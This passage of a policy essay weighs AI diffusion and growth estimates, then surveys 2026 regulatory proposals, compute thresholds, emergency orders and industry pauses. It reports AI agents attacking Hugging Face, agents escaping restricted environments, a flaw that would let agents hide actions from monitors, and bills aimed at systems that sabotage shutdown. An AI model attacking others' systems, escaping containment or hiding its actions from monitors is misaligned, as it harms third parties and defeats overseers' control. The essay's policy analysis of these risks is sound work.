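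The number of users is less informative. Over a billion people use conversational AI every week, but Kapoor and Narayanan respond to such figures that "deployment is not diffusion". Almost a year after OpenAI added its slower but more capable "thinking" models to ChatGPT, less than 1% of users chose them on any given day. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but apparently had only about 200 million a year later. Its enormous growth since then shows that people like chatbots, but not that organisations have rebuilt their work around them.

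### Two estimates of the effect on growth

Economists disagree widely about AI's eventual effect, and these data cannot settle the question. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, by no more than 0.66% over ten years. He multiplied the share of the economy made up of tasks that AI would profitably take over or assist with (4.6%) by the cost saving on those tasks (about 14%).

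The formula is hard to object to, but its two inputs, the share of tasks AI affects and the saving on each, come from early studies of generative AI. If AI affected three times as many tasks and saved twice as much on each, the gain would be about 4% over the decade, which would be useful but still only about 0.4 percentage points a year.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, assumes that AI can replace people at almost any work. An economy could then expand its workforce by building more computers, and use the extra output to build still more. They think this could speed up world growth about tenfold, to roughly 30% a year, but they don't think high confidence in the idea is warranted.

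Acemoglu's estimate assumes that AI helps with a limited set of tasks in the next decade, while Erdil and Besiroglu's assumes that it can do nearly all of them. The low elasticity in the GitHub data suggests that the tasks AI can't yet do limit the gains from the tasks it can do, which favours Acemoglu's estimate for now. But the data don't show when AI will be able to do the remaining tasks.

### Dangers that don't depend on diffusion

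If Kapoor and Narayanan are right about the economy, governments would have time to prepare for mass unemployment, but not necessarily for the dangers that can come from a few frontier models. The table sorts the main dangers by what has to spread before they can do harm.

| Danger | What has to spread first | Does slow diffusion give governments time? |
|---|---|---|
| Mass job losses | AI across most firms in an occupation | Yes |
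| Unfair decisions in hiring or welfare | AI in the organisations that decide | Yes, though early users can still do harm |
| Psychological harm from chatbots | Personal use, which is already widespread | Little |
| A biological attack with AI's help | Access for one capable group | No |
| Hacking with AI, or by AI agents | Access for one attacker, or none beyond the developer | No |
| Loss of control over an advanced system | Nothing beyond the developer | No |

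OpenAI was still testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July, so the attack didn't depend on customers adopting them. Thompson accepts Kapoor and Narayanan's economic argument but thinks AI's risks are abnormal, partly because even its developers can't foresee them, and could justify extraordinary government action.

In their reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan grant that an attacker doesn't need to go through the slow process by which organisations adopt AI. Their case about misuse has always rested on a separate argument about whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more and how well society can withstand an attack. One can therefore accept their economic argument but reject their view of safety, as Thompson does.

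#### Resilience instead of restriction

They propose resilience, which means strengthening society's defences instead of limiting who can have powerful AI. In computer security, programs that find software flaws at a superhuman scale have been free to download for years. Attackers and defenders could both use them, but defenders had better access to their own systems, so security improved. To use biological weapons, they point out, an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials whether or not the attacker used AI.

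They think restricting access would work badly. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but AI has no equivalent. They also estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the most advanced ones. Keeping dangerous capabilities scarce would therefore require ever harsher controls on research and open-weight models. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, takes the risk of catastrophic misuse more seriously but also thinks strict limits on access would be ineffective and would damage freedom.

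The history of computer security is less reassuring than Kapoor and Narayanan suggest. They admit that attackers were ahead for a while, when teenagers could bring down leading websites, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended now. Society could recover from those attacks, but it might not recover in the same way from an engineered pandemic, so a period in which attackers are ahead matters much more. Screening DNA orders helps only if nearly every supplier does it.

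Resilience doesn't remove the pacing problem either, because it needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government is not known for competence at these things. If the public gets each new capability within a few months, defenders have about that long to prepare. Of the AI laws compared earlier, only China's generative AI measures went from proposal to application that quickly. Governments can fix software and fund laboratories without a new law, but they still have to decide to do so before an attack. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time.

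#### If the laboratory doesn't need the outside world

Loss of control is a harder case for Kapoor and Narayanan's framework, because it could begin inside a single company. As Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* points out, *AI 2027* describes a company building superintelligence in relative isolation, whereas Kapoor and Narayanan expect progress to depend on feedback from real use. If they are right, slow adoption outside the company would also slow progress inside it.

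This is most doubtful in programming and AI research. An AI company can write a tool, adopt it and reorganise around it without waiting for a hospital or a regulator, and METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this has already sped up Anthropic's research. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that even self-improving AI would run into limits that better technical design can't remove, such as the need for experiments on people and organisations. They also think people can keep control of AI systems without first working out how to give them the right goals. But in a footnote to their AI as Normal Technology guide, they accept that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

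## Rules built to adapt, and proposals to slow AI down

If people can lose control of an AI system inside the company that is building it, slow diffusion gives governments no time to prepare. They would have to shorten the regulatory lag, *L*, or lengthen the time left, *T*. Most ways of shortening *L* are meant to spare legislators from passing a new law for every new capability.

### Letting officials change the details

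A legislature can put the principles in a statute and leave the details to a body that can revise them. The EU did this for general-purpose models. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a code of practice explains how. Independent experts began writing the code in September 2024 and published it on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the 2 May deadline and about three weeks before the duties began to apply. Even so, they finished in less than ten months, while standards bodies have been working on the high-risk rules since 2023.

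Signing the code is voluntary. Meta refused, but it must still comply with the Act. The Commission can also amend the Act's compute threshold by a delegated act, a secondary rule that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months. But the Commission can revise only what legislators thought to delegate. Its 2021 draft of the Act had no chapter on general-purpose models, so a power to update the draft's details wouldn't have helped much when ChatGPT appeared.

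The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill that Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, would leave even the testing methods open. The government would license private verifiers to assess the largest developers. A verifier would have to explain in its application how its methods will keep up with the technology, and would lose its licence if they became obsolete. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes this model, expects competing verifiers to keep pace with the science. Competition could also make assessments weaker, because developers would choose their own verifier and might prefer a lenient one. The bill requires rules on conflicts of interest, but it also protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits, even if a model they assessed causes a catastrophe.

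### Compute thresholds

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. The FRONTIER Act and California's SB 53 use a threshold of 10²⁶. Training compute appeals to legislators because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows exactly what the model will be able to do.

The measure weakens as training methods improve. If the computing power needed to reach a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, an ability that first required 10²⁷ FLOP would fall below the 10²⁶ threshold in about 25 months. Developers also keep training bigger models, so more and more ordinary ones pass the threshold. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the threshold to exclude ordinary models, but only Congress could lower it to cover capable models trained with less computing power.

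The bill closes one gap by counting the computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. But it leaves open the gap that worries Bengio and colleagues, because it doesn't count the computing a model uses to answer a question.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill, sets its thresholds in money instead. It would cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at current cloud prices, and that bring in at least $500 million a year, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. As computing gets cheaper, the amount of it needed to reach the $100 million threshold rises automatically. The bill might not cover a powerful model that a company keeps in-house, because such a model earns nothing from customers.

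### Triggers based on capability

A rule can instead refer to what a model can do. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that developers test for dangerous capabilities and pause when they find them. It describes four versions. In the loosest, only public pressure makes a developer pause. In the second, developers agree to pause together under conditions they have set. In the third, they agree to pause together if any one of their models fails a shared auditor's tests. In the strictest, the law requires both the tests and the pause.

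OpenAI already applies a trigger of this kind to itself. On 7 August it determined that its Astra model might have critical hacking capabilities and then required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). But OpenAI set the threshold and judged the evidence itself, and it can change the rule.

A legal trigger needs a definition that courts can apply. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence that would also cover systems with "precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people or modify their own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Crowell & Moring also lists the ability to speed up AI research and to enter secured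 systems without permission. Some existing models do several of these things, so the ban might cover products people use today, depending on how many criteria a model has to meet.

### Reports, audits and lawsuits

The FRONTIER Act would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department, and 24 hours to tell law enforcement if lives are in immediate danger. If the Medicare breach counted as a loss of control, OpenAI would have violated the act by waiting 29 days to report it, though the report would have gone to the US government, not the Australian government.

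The 72-hour rule probably wouldn't apply, however, if a test showed that a model could attack a power grid but the model had done nothing yet, because a capability isn't an incident. Officials might instead learn of the danger from the summaries of in-house risks that large developers would send every three months. A verifier who concluded that an earlier assessment no longer held would have to report this within seven days.

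Outside reviewers find problems that companies miss. In a pilot review at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

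Mandatory verification would start slowly. If the FRONTIER Act became law on 1 July 2027, officials would have until late December to write the licensing rules. If the first verifier got its licence three months later, the largest developers would have until March 2029 to hire one, and the first report might not come until September 2029, more than halfway through the five-year period.

Liability law needs no such preparation, though it compensates victims only after the harm. Crowell & Moring describe two bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, that would let victims sue the developers and operators of agents that hack them.

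### Emergency orders

The fastest tool in the FRONTIER Act is an order from the commerce secretary suspending a model's development, release or in-house use. The order would bind the developer as soon as officials served it. It would apply to a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", which means a present or impending risk of one incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage.

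A provisional order would need only a preliminary judgement and could last up to 45 days. The developer could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. Courts could hear only constitutional challenges to the order until the secretary made it final. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding based on the facts at the time. This requirement is a better safeguard than the expiry date in the Patriot Act, which Congress kept extending.

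The US government already has some power of this kind, since it used export controls against Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fortune (2026) reports that both models were unavailable for several weeks, and that the administration was restricting models with few rules and little transparency. The bill would replace some of this discretion with a procedure, making the new orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophe.

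Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow this in some cases. The Department of Homeland Security could act if a system sabotaged an instruction to shut down or hid its actions from monitors. The department could start by disabling one capability or reducing the system's computing power.

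### One capability, three routes

Suppose the FRONTIER Act is already law, a verifier is working inside an AI company, and a test there shows that an unreleased model can shut down a regional power grid without human help. The verifier might take a week to see the result and judge the danger imminent, and would then have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary. In that case, the government would know within 10 days of the test.

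| Route | Who decides | In force after | What it can do | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency order | Commerce secretary | 12 days | Stop or restrict one developer's model | 45 days, then 90 days at a time |
| Delegated rule | Commerce Department | 6 to 14 months | Change details that the Act lets officials set | Until officials change it |
| New statute | Legislature | 9 to 52 months | Almost anything | Until the legislature changes it |

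The estimate for the emergency order assumes that the secretary takes two days to act. The range for a delegated rule runs from 180 days, which the bill allows for its first rules, to 401 days, the median for American rules. The range for a statute runs from the time the EU's Digital Omnibus took to the time the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models took.

The emergency order is fast but temporary. The secretary would have to renew it once to keep it in force until a delegated rule arrived on schedule, or three times if the rule took the median time. If Congress took as long as the EU did over general-purpose models, the secretary would have to renew the order 16 times, finding each time that the catastrophe was still imminent.

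The order would also bind only that developer and those who work with it. If a rival reached the same capability in the spring, the secretary would need a second order, and no order could bind a developer in China. Without a verifier, officials might wait up to three months for the company's next summary. The secretary must also be willing to use the power. Trump, who can fire the commerce secretary, has called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

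### Calls to slow down

Other proposals would slow AI development to give the law more time. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but the leading companies carried on. In 2026, people inside those companies began asking for something similar.

Staff at leading AI companies published the "Pacing the Frontier" letter on 28 July. The AI Daily Brief quotes its central complaint: "The world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace." According to Fortune, the signatories want countries to work together to build tools that can verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

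On 12 September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) went further and called for companies to improve their models more slowly. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* had compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. His view had since hardened because AI was speeding up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months, misaligned agents could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

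The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators permanent access, much like that of its own staff.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed that development should slow, but Trump dismissed the idea. In November, Amodei proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to Zvi’s *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei presents them as a minimum and opposes broad preemption of state laws.

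Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models become critically capable. If the best 80% time horizon keeps doubling every four months, it would reach a working year in April 2029, after about seven more doublings. Slowing each doubling to six months would delay that by about 14 months. The two-year delay Amodei mentions would require a doubling time of about 7.4 months, close to METR's original estimate for the period since 2019, a pace people already called very fast.

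A broader bill from Sanders and Casar would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then submit plans before building a system and need approval before releasing it.

Under this bill, the pause would last until the government made rules. Judging by earlier American rules, that could take from two years to more than seven. Delay would cost the companies money, giving them a reason to help finish the rules, but officials who opposed AI could prolong the pause by doing nothing. The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group that wants stronger safeguards, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach", Roll Call reports.

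### What the pauses of 2026 achieved

OpenAI's pauses are the best-documented evidence that a leading company can stop some of its work.

| When | Length | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| July, after the Hugging Face attack | Varied; some work resumed "fairly quickly" | Frontier models running code or using internet tools in research clusters | Work without those tools |
| Announced 18 August | Two weeks | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Other research and customer products |
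| Announced 18 August | Not stated | OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller training runs and tests |
| September | 11 days, to 1 October | Reinforcement learning and in-house use of frontier models | Security tests in which agents tried to escape |

The August and September pauses lasted 25 days in total, so they would have delayed OpenAI's next models by less than a month even if they had stopped all its progress. The EU needed 250 days just to pass the Digital Omnibus. The pauses did give OpenAI time to repair its security. During the September pause, agents escaped their restricted environments and reached the internet through previously unknown flaws, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

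OpenAI said the August measures came at "great cost" and that monitoring now adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the work it covers. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites experts who said that investigating the attack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million in computing. A company of OpenAI's size can easily afford that. But OpenAI alone decided what to pause, when to pause it and when to restart, and its competitors weren't bound to do the same. The pauses show that short, partial stops are feasible, but Amodei and Sanders each want much more.

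### Could the US slow down alone?

Politicians most often object that China would catch up. Trump told the UN in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Anthropic itself argues that democracies must lead in AI.

A country that slows down alone and wants to stay ahead can gain no more time than its original lead. The best Chinese models were about seven months behind American ones in early 2026. If the US slowed to one doubling every six months while China continued at one every four, China would catch up after roughly 21 months. By then, American models would be about seven months behind where they would have been without the slowdown, which is less than the year or two Amodei wants.

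In reply, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. If so, the American lead would last longer. The newsletter mtslive, in *America First*, goes further, claiming that only the US can produce a frontier model. Amodei's own answer is to lengthen the lead by restricting exports of advanced chips and preventing the theft and copying of models.

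That answer makes the third step of his plan harder. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development through technological barriers. Yet researchers at Fudan University say a pause of the kind Anthropic discussed in June would need both the US and China, because well-resourced laboratories in each country would have to stop under the same conditions. The US would be asking China to cooperate while denying it chips. Countries have made arms agreements in worse circumstances, but they have rarely done so within months.

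### Checking that everyone has slowed

An agreement between rivals also needs inspection. The blog Continuations proposes a system modelled on nuclear inspections, in which inspectors would track advanced chips and visit data centres. Only a few companies make these chips, so new chips would be fairly easy to count. Inspectors would find it harder to tell what the chips are doing, since the same machines can train a model or serve customers. A better algorithm wouldn't show up in a chip count either. Amodei's embedded evaluators could see the training itself, but a government that distrusts foreigners would be slow to let them into its most valuable laboratories.

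Within one country, competition law may prevent a coordinated pause, because companies that agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel. Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) warned of this in June, and Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination will need government support. A company can still pause by itself, as OpenAI did, but Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why few will do so for long. All of them might be better off if everyone slowed down, but each gains by racing whatever the others do. A law requiring everyone to pause could solve both problems, but governments would then have to pass that law before they gained any time to legislate.

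### Who would pay for a slowdown?

Slower progress would postpone benefits as well as dangers. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, so by his own estimate a year's delay could mean a great many deaths. He thinks AI's risks justify the delay, and that researchers can learn much from current models in the meantime. Continuations argues that businesses are years away from making full use of existing models. The evidence on diffusion supports this for most firms, but less so for medical research, where a laboratory might use a better model at once.

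Axios reports that roughly 40% of the stock market depends on expectations about AI. A slowdown that lowered those expectations could hurt people's savings well before it prevented any harm, which gives politicians another reason to hesitate.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unrestrained race is dangerous but objects to letting Amodei set the pace. Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public, and a limit on progress could protect its position. Rules can be written to reduce that risk. For example, the heaviest duties in the FRONTIER Act would fall only on developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A cap on capabilities, however, would stop even a small newcomer from overtaking the leader. This is a good argument for having public officials set any limit, though they would still depend on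 the leading companies for much of their information.

Finally, the alarm may be false. If the commerce secretary suspended all of Anthropic's models for 45 days, the company would lose about $8 billion at its July rate of revenue, and its customers would lose tools they rely on. The secretary could limit the damage by restricting one capability or one group of users. The 45-day limit also makes a mistake easier to correct than it was under the recombinant DNA guidelines, which took two and a half years to revise. The Sanders–Casar pause has no comparable time limit, so correcting it could take another act of Congress.
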